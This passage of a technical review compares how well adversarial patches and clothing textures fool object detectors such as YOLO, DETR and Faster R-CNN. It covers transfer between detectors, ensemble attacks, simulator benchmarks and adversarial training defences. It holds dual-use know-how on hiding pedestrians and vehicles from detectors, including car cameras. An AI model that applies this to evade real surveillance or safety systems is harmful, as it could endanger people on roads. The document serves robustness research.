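Thomas, Mkpong-Ruffin and colleagues (2026) compare YOLOv8, DETR, SSD and Faster R-CNN in *How the Architectural Design of the Detection Model Can Enhance the Effect of Adversarial Patches*. Its abstract describes comparative, structural and probing approaches. It reports that initial experiments, in which patches substantially degraded YOLOv8, led to the wider comparison. It also reports that design choices contribute to both resilience and fragility, but gives no scores or ranking.

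Two of the same researchers also worked on *Study of AI Object Detection* (Hopson, Boonthum-Denecke and Mkpong-Ruffin, 2026), an earlier study of YOLOv8. It used Photoshop to overlay cheetah and giraffe patterns on pictures of a cow, a horse, a dog and an elephant. Each pattern covered the whole animal, half of it or only the body, for a total of 24 combinations. The researchers did not optimise the patterns against any detector, so these were not adversarial patches in the sense used here.

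YOLOv8 failed to label the animal correctly in three cases, all involving the horse. When giraffe markings covered the horse's whole body, YOLOv8 labeled it a "giraffe" with a confidence of 0.89. It labeled the cow and the elephant correctly every time, and its confidence for them never fell by more than 0.02. YOLOv11, a later version, failed in four cases, again only on the horse. A horse in giraffe markings looks somewhat like a giraffe, so these errors show that YOLOv8 relies partly on surface texture, but not how well it would withstand a pattern computed to defeat it.

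## Patches computed for a different detector

An attacker who wants to evade a camera usually doesn't know which detector it uses, but can compute a patch on a public detector and hope it works on the unknown one. Many comparisons of detectors use such transferred patches because computing a separate attack for every model takes a lot of time. The resulting rankings are hard to interpret, since the damage depends on both the detector used to compute the patch and the one being tested.

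### Why a patch can transfer at all

Suppose detector B gives a person a score, and g_B is the gradient of that score with respect to the patch's pixels. A small change δ to the patch changes the score by about g_B · δ. An attacker with access to B would move directly against g_B. An attacker who has only detector A moves against A's gradient, g_A. For changes of the same size, the fraction of the possible damage that A's patch does to B is

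(g_A · g_B) / (|g_A| |g_B|)

which is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. If the cosine is 0.3, the patch lowers B's score by 30% as much as B's own patch would. If the gradients are unrelated, the cosine is close to zero and the patch does little beyond covering part of the person. The formula holds only for small changes, and a finished patch is the result of thousands of steps, but it shows what transfer requires. The two detectors have to respond to the same patterns.

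Shared training images are one reason a patch computed for one detector might fool another. Bayer and colleagues tested 28 detectors and Huang and colleagues tested eight, all trained on COCO. Bayer and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which attacks transferred better between detectors whose training sets overlapped more.

Wu and colleagues provide more direct evidence in their work on the invisibility cloak, where they retrained several detectors from scratch and tested old patches on the new weights. Their YOLOv2 patch cut AP on people from 63.6% to 10.7% on the original YOLOv2 and from 62.7% to 7.5% on the retrained one. The patch evidently exploited something that YOLOv2 reliably learns from COCO. The corner patch that Labarbarie and colleagues tested on different YOLOv2 weights lost nearly all its effect, but they had optimised it for a single position away from the object.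 Wu and colleagues put theirs on the person and optimised it over 10,000 photographs with random changes in size, angle and lighting.

Patches can also transfer between classes. Wu and colleagues computed one patch to hide buses and another to hide horses, then pasted them onto people in PASCAL VOC images. With either patch, the detector's AP on people was 16.0%, compared with 35.8% with a plain grey patch and 83.3% with no patch. The two patches therefore probably damage features that the detector uses for many classes.

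Some of what a patch exploits is specific to one detector design. When Bayer and colleagues ran their 280 patches through an image classifier and compared the resulting features, patches computed for the same detector family tended to cluster.

### How to read a transfer matrix

In a transfer matrix, each row is a source detector, which the attacker used to compute the patch, and each column is a target detector, on which the patch is tested. When the source and target are the same, the attack is white-box. The table shows part of Wu and colleagues' published matrix, with AP for people in COCO images.

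| Source of the patch | Faster R-CNN, single map | Faster R-CNN, pyramid | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 78.7% | 82.2% | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Plain grey | 45.9% | 50.0% | 48.0% | 65.6% |
| Faster R-CNN, single map | 24.5% | 31.4% | 37.9% | 57.6% |
| Faster R-CNN, pyramid | 20.9% | 23.5% | 22.6% | 40.2% |
| YOLOv2 | 21.1% | 21.5% | 10.7% | 18.1% |
| YOLOv3 | 28.3% | 31.5% | 20.0% | 17.8% |

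Patches are best compared down a column, where the target is the same. Comparing targets along a row is less reliable because the detectors start from different scores and are affected differently by having part of the person covered. The grey row helps to correct for that. On YOLOv3, for example, the detector's own patch removed 47.8 points more than grey did, compared with 25.4 for the patch from the pyramid version of Faster R-CNN and 8.0 for the patch from the single-map version.

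Wu and colleagues conclude that YOLO patches transfer well to Faster R-CNN but that Faster R-CNN patches work less well on YOLO. However, the YOLOv2 patch worked better against Faster R-CNN than the patches computed for that detector, so those patches were probably weaker than they could have been, perhaps because they attacked only the first of its two stages. The asymmetry may therefore be due more to the quality of those patches than to YOLO's resistance to patches computed for other detectors.

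The exact pattern matters too. Wu and colleagues noticed that their YOLOv2 patch looked like a crowd in a painting by Georges Seurat, so they tried a piece of the painting as a patch, but it was not consistently better than plain grey. Printing also weakened transfer. Sweatshirts printed with the YOLOv2 pattern hid the wearer from YOLOv2 about half the time but did not work well against the other detectors.

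### AdvSerial: from YOLO to other designs and back

Huang and colleagues computed separate versions of AdvSerial, their clothing texture, for YOLOv2, YOLOv3, YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR. They tested each version on the other detectors. Their attack success rate (ASR) is the share of cases in which the detector misses the person, mislabels them or draws a box that fits too poorly.

| Texture computed for | Tested on | ASR |
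|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | YOLOv2 | 87.05% |
| Deformable DETR | YOLO versions | 74.10–74.67% |
| YOLO versions | Deformable DETR | 16.19–61.90% |
| YOLO versions | Faster R-CNN | 3.81–29.90% |

Textures transferred best within the YOLO family. Transfer between Deformable DETR and YOLO was much stronger in one direction than in the other. Huang and colleagues attribute both results to differences in detection heads and training objectives. But the other two detectors both use ResNet-50 backbones and the YOLO detectors don't, so the transfer matrix can't separate the effects of the head from those of the backbone.

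The figures for Faster R-CNN conflict with another table in the same paper, where the texture computed for YOLOv2 had an ASR of 79.24% on Faster R-CNN at an IoU threshold of 0.5. That is far above the 29.90% that is supposed to be the maximum for any YOLO texture. Nearly all the percentages in both places correspond to whole numbers out of 525, so the two tests probably used the same number of images. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The minimum of the lower range, 3.81%, is also suspicious because it is below the 5.52% that a plain white pattern achieved on Faster R-CNN in the other table. So it is unclear whether AdvSerial transfers to Faster R-CNN very well or hardly at all.

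Other patterns computed for YOLOv2 had an ASR between 20% and 30% on Faster R-CNN. This seems much weaker than the transfer that Wu and colleagues found, but the test images differ, and people who are easy to detect are harder to hide. A grey patch removed 39% of AP on people in the COCO photographs used by Wu and colleagues, whereas grey clothing made Faster R-CNN fail in only 5.90% of cases in the tests by Huang and colleagues.

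Huang and colleagues also tested patterns computed for YOLOv2 on the smallest variants of three much newer YOLO detectors. The table gives recall, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Pattern, computed for YOLOv2 | YOLOv8n | YOLOv10n | YOLOv12n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch by Thys and colleagues | 92.00% | 96.65% | 95.43% |
| AdvReal, an earlier clothing pattern | 82.86% | 85.88% | 92.57% |
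| AdvSerial | 63.81% | 67.05% | 92.38% |

A patch that transfers to one YOLO model evidently may not transfer to another. AdvSerial hid about a third of the people from YOLOv8n and YOLOv10n but very few from YOLOv12n, which uses attention in its backbone. Results from one small model aren't enough to show that attention caused the difference.

Huang and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that AdvSerial's advantage over other patterns grows on YOLOv10n. They argue that detectors without NMS, such as YOLOv10n, are easier to fool because no duplicate box can replace a suppressed one. But recall with AdvSerial was 19.1 points lower than with AdvReal on YOLOv8n, which uses NMS, and 18.8 points lower on YOLOv10n.

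### Twenty-eight real-time detectors

Bayer and colleagues ran a larger and more uniform experiment, testing each of their 280 patches on all 28 detectors from the YOLOv7, YOLOv8, YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLO-NAS and RT-DETR families. They centred each patch on the person's box and scaled its sides to three quarters of the box's shorter side, so it would cover 28% of a box 100 pixels wide and 200 pixels tall. They measured the fall in mAP on INRIA Person and on COCO images that contain people.

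Larger source models usually produced more effective patches than smaller ones from the same family. Patches from the larger YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 models were the most effective overall, and these models were also among the hardest to fool with patches from other families. One possible reason is that a larger model relies on more varied evidence for a person, so a patch has to suppress more patterns to defeat it, some of which other detectors also use. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

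Patches from RT-DETR, YOLO-NAS and the two smallest YOLOv8 models transferred worst. The ranking of the patches was similar on both datasets, although they were computed only on INRIA Person images.

YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 patches degraded RT-DETR's detection more than its own patches did, and most other families' patches degraded YOLO-NAS more than its own did. The RT-DETR and YOLO-NAS patches were therefore weak even against the detectors they were computed for. A patch with little effect on its own detector has little effect to carry over to others, so poor transfer from RT-DETR patches doesn't show that RT-DETR relies on different image features from YOLO. A transfer matrix should always include the white-box results, which measure each patch's effect on its own detector.

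Bayer and colleagues also pasted on plain squares in different shades of grey. All the detectors were sensitive to mid-grey, halfway between black and white. The researchers suggest that training causes this, because training software often fills blank margins, or the gaps between pictures combined into one, with exactly that shade. A detector may therefore learn that mid-grey areas never contain objects.

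Other studies offer little support for this idea. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* compares plain white, grey and random-noise patches on YOLOv5, SSD and Faster R-CNN. White patches did the most damage to all three detectors on both COCO and PASCAL VOC. On COCO, YOLOv5's mAP was 53.8% with white patches and 58.9% with grey. The paper doesn't give its shade of grey, so the comparison isn't exact. Retraining a detector with a different padding colour would be a better test, which Bayer and colleagues leave to future work. Until someone runs that test, a study that uses mid-grey as its only control may understate how much the computed pattern contributes.

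### Two DETR descendants with opposite results

Patches computed for Deformable DETR transferred well to YOLO in the AdvSerial study, but patches computed for RT-DETR transferred badly to YOLO in the study by Bayer and colleagues, even though both detectors descend from DETR.

Patch quality is the most likely cause. Huang and colleagues optimised their patches for 1,500 passes through the training data, while Bayer and colleagues used 100 passes and cut the step size to a tenth after every 25. The earlier examples with Swin and DeiT showed that poor optimiser settings can make attacks on transformers fail. Bayer and colleagues used the same settings for all 28 detectors, which is fair in one sense but favours the designs those settings suit.

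The two attacks also lower different scores. AdvSerial lowers the confidence of the box that best fits the real person, while Bayer and colleagues lower the highest class score among all the boxes in the image. If that score belongs to an object the patch doesn't cover, such as a car in the background, the optimiser gets little information about how to hide the person. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because Bayer and colleagues also targeted the highest class score for YOLOv9 and got strong patches.

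AdvSerial also covers most of the body, which gives it far more room for patterns that several detectors respond to. The YOLO versions in its matrix (YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and YOLOv5) are older than the ones Bayer and colleagues tested (YOLOv7 to YOLOv10). A texture computed for Deformable DETR might do much less damage to the newer detectors, just as the texture computed for YOLOv2 did much less damage to YOLOv12n.

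Huang and colleagues provide some further evidence that Deformable DETR is a good source. They rendered their textures on people in simulated streets, under five weather and lighting conditions. The Deformable DETR texture had a higher ASR than the YOLOv5 texture in all five, for example 79.17% against 69.44% in fog. The Faster R-CNN texture was the weakest in four. They don't name the detector used for this test, but the accompanying pictures show YOLOv5's confidence scores. If YOLOv5 was the target, the transferred texture worked better than the white-box one, which again suggests that a patch's quality can matter more than whether its source matches the target.

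Deformable DETR and RT-DETR also differ in design, which could affect how well patches computed for them work on YOLO models. Neither study ran the test needed to find out, which is to compute patches for both detectors with the same objective and patch size, check that each patch works on its own detector, and then test them on the same YOLO models.

### PADetBench: 48 detectors in a driving simulator

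Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *PADetBench*, compared many more detectors using patterns that other researchers had already published. They put 23 physical attacks into CARLA, a driving simulator, and tested 48 detectors, not including SSD, on the rendered images. The simulator let them repeat exactly the same weather, camera angles and distances for every attack, which is nearly impossible outdoors. They didn't compute new patterns for the 48 detectors, so the benchmark mostly measures transfer. Some of the patterns came from attacks on aerial detection or on software that estimates distance from a photograph, rather than attacks on ordinary object detectors.

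Lian and colleagues prefer recall to AP because recall directly measures the share of objects the detector finds. By recall, YOLO versions, the one-stage detector RTMDet and the DETR descendant DDQ were the most robust to attacks on vehicles. The table gives results for eight detectors. ACTIVE was the strongest vehicle attack, and "noise" is a random pattern on the car.

| Detector | Recall, ordinary car | Recall, noise | Recall, ACTIVE | AP50, ordinary car | AP50, ACTIVE |
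|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 97.5% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 88.6% | 74.4% |
| YOLOv8 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 90.3% | 92.9% | 76.1% |
| DDQ | 98.3% | 97.6% | 97.2% | 80.9% | 45.7% |
| DAB-DETR | 98.0% | 90.9% | 92.8% | 83.8% | 19.4% |
| Deformable DETR | 95.4% | 90.7% | 70.4% | 82.7% | 37.1% |
| VarifocalNet | 97.7% | 80.2% | 48.6% | 87.4% | 20.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | 84.6% | 47.9% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 14.1% |
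| DETR | 74.6% | 32.8% | 23.2% | 63.6% | 4.8% |

Good performance on ordinary images did not predict robustness. VarifocalNet, a one-stage detector, found ordinary cars as reliably as YOLOv5 did, but ACTIVE halved VarifocalNet's recall and barely affected YOLOv5's.

ACTIVE removed 68% of Faster R-CNN's recall and 69% of DETR's. However, random noise alone removed 43% and 56%, slightly more than the eight vehicle attacks did on average (41% and 52%). Both detectors apparently do worse on any strangely painted car, so most of their losses don't show a particular weakness to optimised patterns.

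The DETR descendants also look much more robust when measured by recall than by AP50. Under ACTIVE, DAB-DETR kept 95% of its recall but only 23% of its AP50. DDQ kept 99% of its recall but only 56% of its AP50, and YOLOv5 kept 84% of its AP50. Recall counts a correct box however many false boxes outrank it, while AP penalizes those false boxes. The evaluation probably also included boxes with very low confidence, which a working system would discard. If so, a detector that always returns a fixed number of boxes can keep a high recall even when its confidence in the car has collapsed. DDQ's apparent robustness is therefore much less certain than YOLOv5's, which shows up in both metrics.

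When the targets were people, most attacks lowered the detectors' recall by less than 20%, and some raised it. The patch by Thys and colleagues cut Faster R-CNN's recall from 69.0% to 63.9% and DETR's only from 89.3% to 88.9%, while YOLOv5's rose from 81.4% to 83.6%. DETR looks more robust than Faster R-CNN here, although it was no better on cars. Lian and colleagues point out that most attacks on people are flat patches, which suit a narrow range of views, while the stronger vehicle attacks take the object's shape into account. In their separate test on YOLOv7, the attacks were more effective when bad weather, darkness and long distances were left out.

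The detectors also differ in how long they were trained. The YOLOv5 models had 300 passes through the training images, the YOLOv8 models had 500, and Faster R-CNN had about 12. Long training can't be the only way to become robust to these attacks, because DDQ was robust after 12 passes. Long training also didn't protect DETR, which had 150 passes.

### Why old patches flatter new detectors

Lian and colleagues note that attack methods lag behind detectors, which they give as a reason recent models look so robust. A patch computed for YOLOv2 contains patterns that lower YOLOv2's scores. Later detectors have new backbones, heads and training procedures, so their gradients point in different directions and the same patterns have less effect. These detectors may still have weaknesses that the old patch was not optimised to exploit.

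The attack by Thys and colleagues is much weaker when the patch was computed for a different detector. Huang and colleagues tested the YOLOv2 patch on YOLOv8n, which still found 92% of people. When Yan and colleagues used the same method to compute a patch for YOLOv8, the detector kept only 16% of its mAP on INRIA Person. The metrics and images differ, but not by enough to explain the gap. Anyone can download YOLOv8's weights, so the second result is a better guide to what a determined attacker could do.

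Researchers make the bias worse by trying many settings and publishing the patch that works best on the detectors they have. Part of that success is specific to those detectors, and some of it is luck, so the patch will usually do worse on detectors that weren't used to select it, which nearly always include newer ones.

PADetBench and the white-box benchmark by Zheng and colleagues both place YOLOv7 near the top and a DETR-type detector near the bottom. But YOLOv5 kept only about half its AP50 on people in the white-box benchmark, where the patches were computed for it. On cars in PADetBench, where Lian and colleagues reused published patterns, it kept 84% of its AP50 even under ACTIVE. The agreement at the extremes is encouraging, but the size of the differences in PADetBench is weak evidence of how each detector would perform if attacked directly.

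### Computing one patch on several detectors

An attacker who doesn't know the target can compute the patch on several detectors at once, which is called an ensemble attack. The optimiser minimises a weighted sum of the detectors' losses,

α₁L₁ + α₂L₂ + … + αₘLₘ

so each step favours changes that lower the scores of several detectors together. Patterns that fool only one of them contribute less. AdvAD, the attack introduced in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, also adjusts the weights α during optimisation to stop one detector from dominating.

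The paper tests every combination of YOLOv5, SSD and Faster R-CNN. The table gives the remaining mAP on COCO, with an asterisk where the target was not part of the ensemble.

| Patch computed on | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain white patch | 53.8% | 45.6% | 52.1% |
| YOLOv5 and SSD | 33.1% | 33.9%* | 21.0% |
| Faster R-CNN and SSD | 28.2%* | 28.3% | 29.0% |
| YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN | 23.6% | 29.3% | 32.1%* |
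| All three | 22.9% | 29.4% | 30.7% |

The patches transferred well to the detector left out. SSD's mAP was 32.1% with a patch computed on the other two detectors, 20 points lower than with a white patch and only 1.4 points higher than with a patch computed on all three. Including the target in an ensemble evidently doesn't guarantee a strong attack on it, since YOLOv5 had a higher mAP against a patch computed on itself and SSD (33.1%) than against one computed on the other two detectors (28.2%). The first of these patches seems to have been optimised mainly against SSD, whose mAP fell to 21.0%.

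A patch computed on several detectors doesn't always transfer better than one computed on a single good source detector. Wu and colleagues computed a patch on YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and a retrained Faster R-CNN together, and it lowered YOLOv3's AP to 29.8%. The patch computed on YOLOv2 alone lowered it further, to 18.1%.

SSD's weakness appears mainly when the attacker computes the patch for SSD itself. In the white-box benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, SSD kept only 20% of its score, while Faster R-CNN kept 48%. The two detectors look about equally robust in AdvAD's comparison with older attacks, where a patch computed on YOLOv5 with the method of Thys and colleagues lowered SSD's mAP by 14.6 points more than a white patch did, and Faster R-CNN's by 12.0 points more.

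### Driving scenes and a stricter measure of success

Most patches are computed on small photographs such as those in INRIA Person, but car cameras record larger images in which pedestrians take up less space. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied transfer from one dataset to another and found that patches computed on images about 600 pixels across work poorly on driving images of 1,200 pixels or more.

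Resizing probably adds to the problem. If a detector shrinks a frame from 1,920 pixels wide to 416, a pedestrian 120 pixels tall shrinks to 26, and a patch 40 pixels wide shrinks to 9, which leaves little of the computed pattern. Cao and colleagues pad images when preparing the attack so that people keep their absolute size.

They also argue that mAP and the usual ASR exaggerate the danger to pedestrians. A patch often breaks one good box into several smaller ones, or leaves a single box around the upper body. These boxes may all fall short of an IoU of 0.5 with the person's true box, so the evaluator records a miss even though a car would probably still brake. Wu and colleagues saw this with their printed shirts. Detected people tended to get several fragmented boxes, which lowered AP more than it lowered the share of people detected.

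Cao and colleagues propose the practical attack success rate (PASR), which counts an attack on an image as successful if it hides at least one person. A person counts as hidden only if no predicted box overlaps them at all. If a patch had an independent 10% chance of hiding each pedestrian, it would succeed on 41% of images with five pedestrians. PASR can therefore be higher on crowded streets even when each pedestrian is no easier to hide, although in a dense crowd a neighbour's box may overlap a hidden person and make the attack count as a failure.

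P³A, an attack by Cao and colleagues, multiplies objectness, class score and IoU in its objective, and needs only one source detector. In the best cases, it reached a PASR of 52% on detectors it was not computed for and 54% on new datasets, in tests with 11 detectors and nine datasets. In a pilot experiment, they tried to lower IoU alone on a single image. IoU fell only to about 0.6, and the detector still found the person. Moving a box off a pedestrian seems much harder than lowering the box's score, so an attack meant to transfer still has to suppress confidence.

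## Backbone, detection head or training: the controlled experiments

Most comparisons use ready-made detectors, and a ready-made YOLO differs from a ready-made DETR in much more than its detection head. DETR usually has a standard ResNet backbone, while YOLO's developers design their own. The two may also differ in image resolution, backbone pretraining, augmentation (altering training images to add variety) and number of parameters. Any of these could change how much damage a patch does.

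Data augmentation can be enough to make one kind of network more robust to patches than another. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) attacked image classifiers with patches covering up to 10% of each picture. A ResNet-50 trained with two strong forms of augmentation scored 52.4% under attack, while DeiT-S, a transformer, scored 47.7%. The more useful of the two was CutMix, which pastes part of one training picture over another, so the network also trains on partly covered objects. YOLO's training software also combines pictures, so some of YOLO's robustness may come from augmentation.

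A controlled comparison changes one part and keeps the rest the same. Researchers test the head by attaching different heads to the same backbone with the same starting weights. They train every version on the same images, at the same resolution and for the same number of passes, then attack each equally hard. Some differences remain because heads vary in size. Researchers test the backbone by keeping the head and swapping the backbone.

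### Three heads on one backbone

Li, Chen and Hu came close to this design in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (2023, revised 2025). They put three heads on a ResNet-50 backbone: Faster R-CNN, the one-stage detector FCOS, and DN-DETR, a version of DETR that trains faster. Their 20-step white-box attack perturbed whole COCO test images rather than adding patches, changing each pixel by at most 4 brightness levels out of 255.

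This attack destroys ordinary detectors, so the comparison depends on adversarial training, which looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L( f(x + δ; θ), y ) ]

The inner part finds the perturbation δ that most increases the detector's error L on image x with correct labels y. The outer part adjusts the weights to reduce that error. Solving the inner part fully at every step is slow, so Li, Chen and Hu instead used one backward pass through the network to update both the perturbation and the weights. This kept the amount of computation close to that of ordinary training.

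They started some detectors from an ordinary backbone and others from a robust one, which had already been adversarially trained as an image classifier. They also tried a robust ConvNeXt-T backbone, a more modern convolutional network of similar size. The table gives AP50 with and without an attack on the classification scores.

| Training and backbone | Faster R-CNN | FCOS | DN-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
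| Standard, ResNet-50 | 62.2% → 0.1% | 60.9% → 1.4% | 61.9% → 0.2% |
| Adversarial, ordinary ResNet-50 | 41.2% → 18.6% | 35.6% → 17.7% | 44.8% → 18.4% |
| Adversarial, robust ResNet-50 | 49.3% → 25.5% | 46.6% → 25.2% | 49.1% → 27.7% |
| Adversarial, robust ConvNeXt-T | 55.4% → 32.4% | 53.8% → 31.7% | 52.0% → 32.0% |

Under attack, the three heads differ by at most 2.5 points in any row. Changing the training or the backbone makes a much larger difference. Adversarial training on detection adds 16 to 19 points, starting from a robust backbone adds another 7 to 9, and ConvNeXt-T adds 4 to 7 more. Li, Chen and Hu conclude that the backbone matters more than the head.

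However, the two largest gains come from training, which also explains part of the third. Li, Chen and Hu compared two robust versions of ConvNeXt-T that differed only in how other researchers had trained them as classifiers. Using the weaker version lowered AP50 under attack by 2 to 3 points. With that version, ConvNeXt-T beat ResNet-50 by 4.3 points on Faster R-CNN and FCOS but by only 1.2 on DN-DETR.

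ConvNeXt-T also raised the scores without an attack. The attack lowered AP50 by 20 to 23 points for the ConvNeXt-T detectors and by 21 to 24 for the robust ResNet-50 ones, so most of the newer backbone's advantage came from a higher starting score. The share of AP50 kept under attack rose more clearly, from 52–56% with ResNet-50 to 58–62% with ConvNeXt-T.

Results differed more between detection heads when the attack targeted boxes as well as classes. With the robust ResNet-50, Faster R-CNN kept 29.3%, DN-DETR 27.4% and FCOS 24.0%. That 5.3-point spread is about as large as the average gain from switching to ConvNeXt-T under the same attack. When the attack targeted only the boxes, Faster R-CNN fell from first to last, with 40.5% compared with 44.4% for FCOS. The finding that heads hardly matter therefore applies mainly to the attack on classification.

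### Why the starting weights matter so much

A robust backbone helps only if later training preserves what it has learned. Li, Chen and Hu tested this with Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC, using perturbations of up to 8 brightness levels. When they trained the robust backbone at the same learning rate as the rest of the detector, AP50 under attack was 21.2%, barely above the 20.0% they got without a robust backbone. With the same design and starting weights, AP50 rose to 32.2% when they trained the backbone at a tenth of that rate, and to 30.0% when they froze its weights. The higher rate probably overwrote the robust features.

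Even after ten times as many training passes, a detector that started from an ordinary backbone still scored well below one with a robust backbone.

Li, Chen and Hu suggest that small disturbances grow as they pass through a network's layers, so suppressing them early helps. In a separate test on a ResNet-50 classifier, they applied adversarial training to only half of the network at a time. Accuracy under attack was 38.6% when they trained the earlier half and 9.9% when they trained the later half. The result fits their explanation, but the test involved no detection head.

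They also moved computation from the heads to the backbone by adding three blocks to ConvNeXt-T and making each head smaller. Faster R-CNN's head shrank from 17.7 million parameters to 7.3 million. AP50 under the classification attack rose by only 0.8 to 1.6 points across the three detectors, and their scores without an attack rose by about as much.

Even a controlled comparison can mislead if the attacks are weak. SSD with the AARD defence had a reported AP50 of 41.5% under attack. When Li, Chen and Hu attacked the released model with the same limit on pixel changes but smaller steps, AP50 fell to 0.7%.

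Their own results for SSD on PASCAL VOC are less controlled than those for the three heads. With their full training method, SSD kept 25.2% and Faster R-CNN kept 32.2%. But SSD used 300 × 300 images and 240 training passes, while Faster R-CNN used 1000 × 600 images and 24 passes, so the gap could come from resolution as easily as from the head.

### Errors and transfer between the controlled models

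The attack mainly caused all three detectors to miss real objects and mistake background for objects. DN-DETR was the best at detecting large objects, with an AP of 49.6% without an attack, compared with about 41% for the other two. All three kept 54–55% of their large-object AP under attack, so DN-DETR's advantage under attack came from its higher starting score.

Li, Chen and Hu also tested images perturbed to attack one detector on the others, and found that attacks transferred more easily between heads than between backbones. Faster R-CNN with ConvNeXt-T is a clear example:

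| Detector used to compute the perturbation | AP50 of Faster R-CNN with ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|
| None | 55.4% |
| The same detector | 32.4% |
| FCOS with ConvNeXt-T (same backbone, different head) | 36.3% |
| Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 (same head, different backbone) | 41.0% |

The difference was much smaller for DN-DETR with ResNet-50. Its AP50 was about 34% with perturbations from other heads on the same backbone, and 35.3% with perturbations from DN-DETR on ConvNeXt-T.

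In this experiment, detectors with the same type of backbone also started from the same robust weights, and training changed those weights slowly, so their backbones may have remained nearly identical. Two detectors with separately trained ResNet-50 backbones might share fewer weaknesses, so the result doesn't show that the backbone's design alone makes attacks transfer.

### The same heads against patches

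Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, tested the same three kinds of detector with patches. PBCAT is a form of adversarial training that combines small, strong changes on objects with a faint change to the whole image. For each training image, it works as follows:

1. Choose a random position inside an object's box, usually near the centre, for a square patch. For Faster R-CNN, the patch's sides are 28% of the box's diagonal.
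2. Divide the patch into 64 smaller squares and keep the 32 where the gradient is largest, since changes there should affect the detector most.
3. Change the pixels in those squares by up to 64 brightness levels out of 255.
4. Add a perturbation of at most 4 levels to the whole image, and train the detector on the result.

Each object has a 50% chance of getting a patch, so the detector also learns from uncovered objects. The detector starts from a robust ResNet-50, as in the study by Li, Chen and Hu.

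The table compares PBCAT with standard training and with the whole-image adversarial training of Li, Chen and Hu. The patch attack uses the method of Thys and colleagues on INRIA Person. The other two attacks cover the clothing of a computer-rendered person, one with a repeating texture and the other with a camouflage pattern. All three are white-box attacks tested digitally, and the figures are AP50 on people.

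| Detector and training | Patch | Repeating texture | Camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, standard | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Faster R-CNN, whole-image | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| Faster R-CNN, PBCAT | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |
| FCOS, standard | 53.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| FCOS, whole-image | 29.9% | 30.1% | 17.7% |
| FCOS, PBCAT | 58.0% | 55.1% | 26.0% |
| DN-DETR, standard | 2.4% | 0.3% | 2.8% |
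| DN-DETR, whole-image | 23.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| DN-DETR, PBCAT | 56.3% | 16.8% | 56.8% |

The detection heads no longer score nearly the same under these attacks. After whole-image training, Faster R-CNN kept 56.1% against the patch and DN-DETR kept 23.5%, a gap of almost 33 points, although both use the same type of backbone. FCOS scored much lower against the patch after whole-image training than after standard training. DN-DETR, which had narrowly led under the whole-image attack on classification, failed completely against both textures.

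No detection head was the most robust against every attack. With PBCAT, DN-DETR was far behind the others against the repeating texture but level with Faster R-CNN against camouflage, where FCOS did worst. The choice of attack evidently matters as much as the choice of head. An attack may also have worked badly on a particular detector, which could explain why the standard FCOS kept 53.9% against the patch but almost nothing against either texture.

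The PBCAT rows aren't fully controlled either. Li, Zhu and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN with pixel changes of up to 64 levels inside the patches, but trained FCOS and DN-DETR with smaller patches and changes of up to 32 levels. This difference may partly explain Faster R-CNN's lead. FCOS and DN-DETR had the same settings, so the gaps between them are better evidence that the head matters.

A broader patch test gave more even results. Li, Zhu and colleagues put small digital patches on objects of all classes in COCO images, without the smoothing needed for printing. After standard training, AP50 was 18.4% for Faster R-CNN, 17.6% for FCOS and 7.3% for DN-DETR. After whole-image training, it was 30.7%, 26.7% and 32.0%. Training alone moved DN-DETR, the DETR-type detector, from last to first, so its weakness after standard training isn't a fixed property of its detection head.

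### What PBCAT's training adds

Training on patches alone gave Faster R-CNN no protection. Its AP50 against the patch attack was 35.4%, slightly below the 37.3% of the standard model. When Li, Zhu and colleagues added the faint whole-image change, AP50 rose to 72.8%, and then to 77.6% when they also chose squares by their gradient. Against the repeating texture, AP50 for these three training methods was 1.6%, 24.9% and 63.3%, in the same order. The paper also gives the last figure as 60.2%, the value in the table above, although the two should match.

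Training with larger patches didn't solve the problem of full-body textures. In a version of PBCAT with fewer, larger squares, doubling the patch's side lengths cut AP50 against the repeating texture from 50.8% to 24.6%. Li, Zhu and colleagues suspect that large patches hide too much of the object for the detector to learn from, whereas a faint change can cover the whole object and leave it recognisable.

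PBCAT also made patches transfer poorly between some heads. FCOS scored 58.0% against its own patch but about 80% against patches computed on the other two detectors. DN-DETR scored 56.3% against its own patch and 59.9% against the one computed on FCOS, so the FCOS patch was nearly as effective as a white-box attack. Li, Zhu and colleagues didn't vary the backbone, so they couldn't check whether patches transfer more easily between heads than between backbones.

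They left YOLO out because no robust versions of its custom backbones are publicly available, and training one on more than a million images was beyond the scope of their study. YOLO is therefore missing from both controlled comparisons of detection heads, although patch researchers attack it more than any other family.

### Stronger clothing textures

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, found a limit to whole-image training. They computed clothing textures for each of the robust Faster R-CNN and FCOS models released by Li, Chen and Hu, without requiring the pattern to look natural. AP50 on people was above 91% for both models with random textures, but fell to 6.0% for Faster R-CNN and 5.2% for FCOS with the computed ones. They didn't test PBCAT.

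They then printed the textures on shirts and trousers and filmed two people turning in circles. An attack succeeded if the detector drew no "person" box with both confidence and IoU above 0.5. Clothes computed for the robust Faster R-CNN defeated it in 76.6% of frames, but clothes computed for the standard version defeated the robust one in only 5.5%, so a test using only the second set would have made the robust detector look almost immune.

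### Retraining the detector and the attacker in turn

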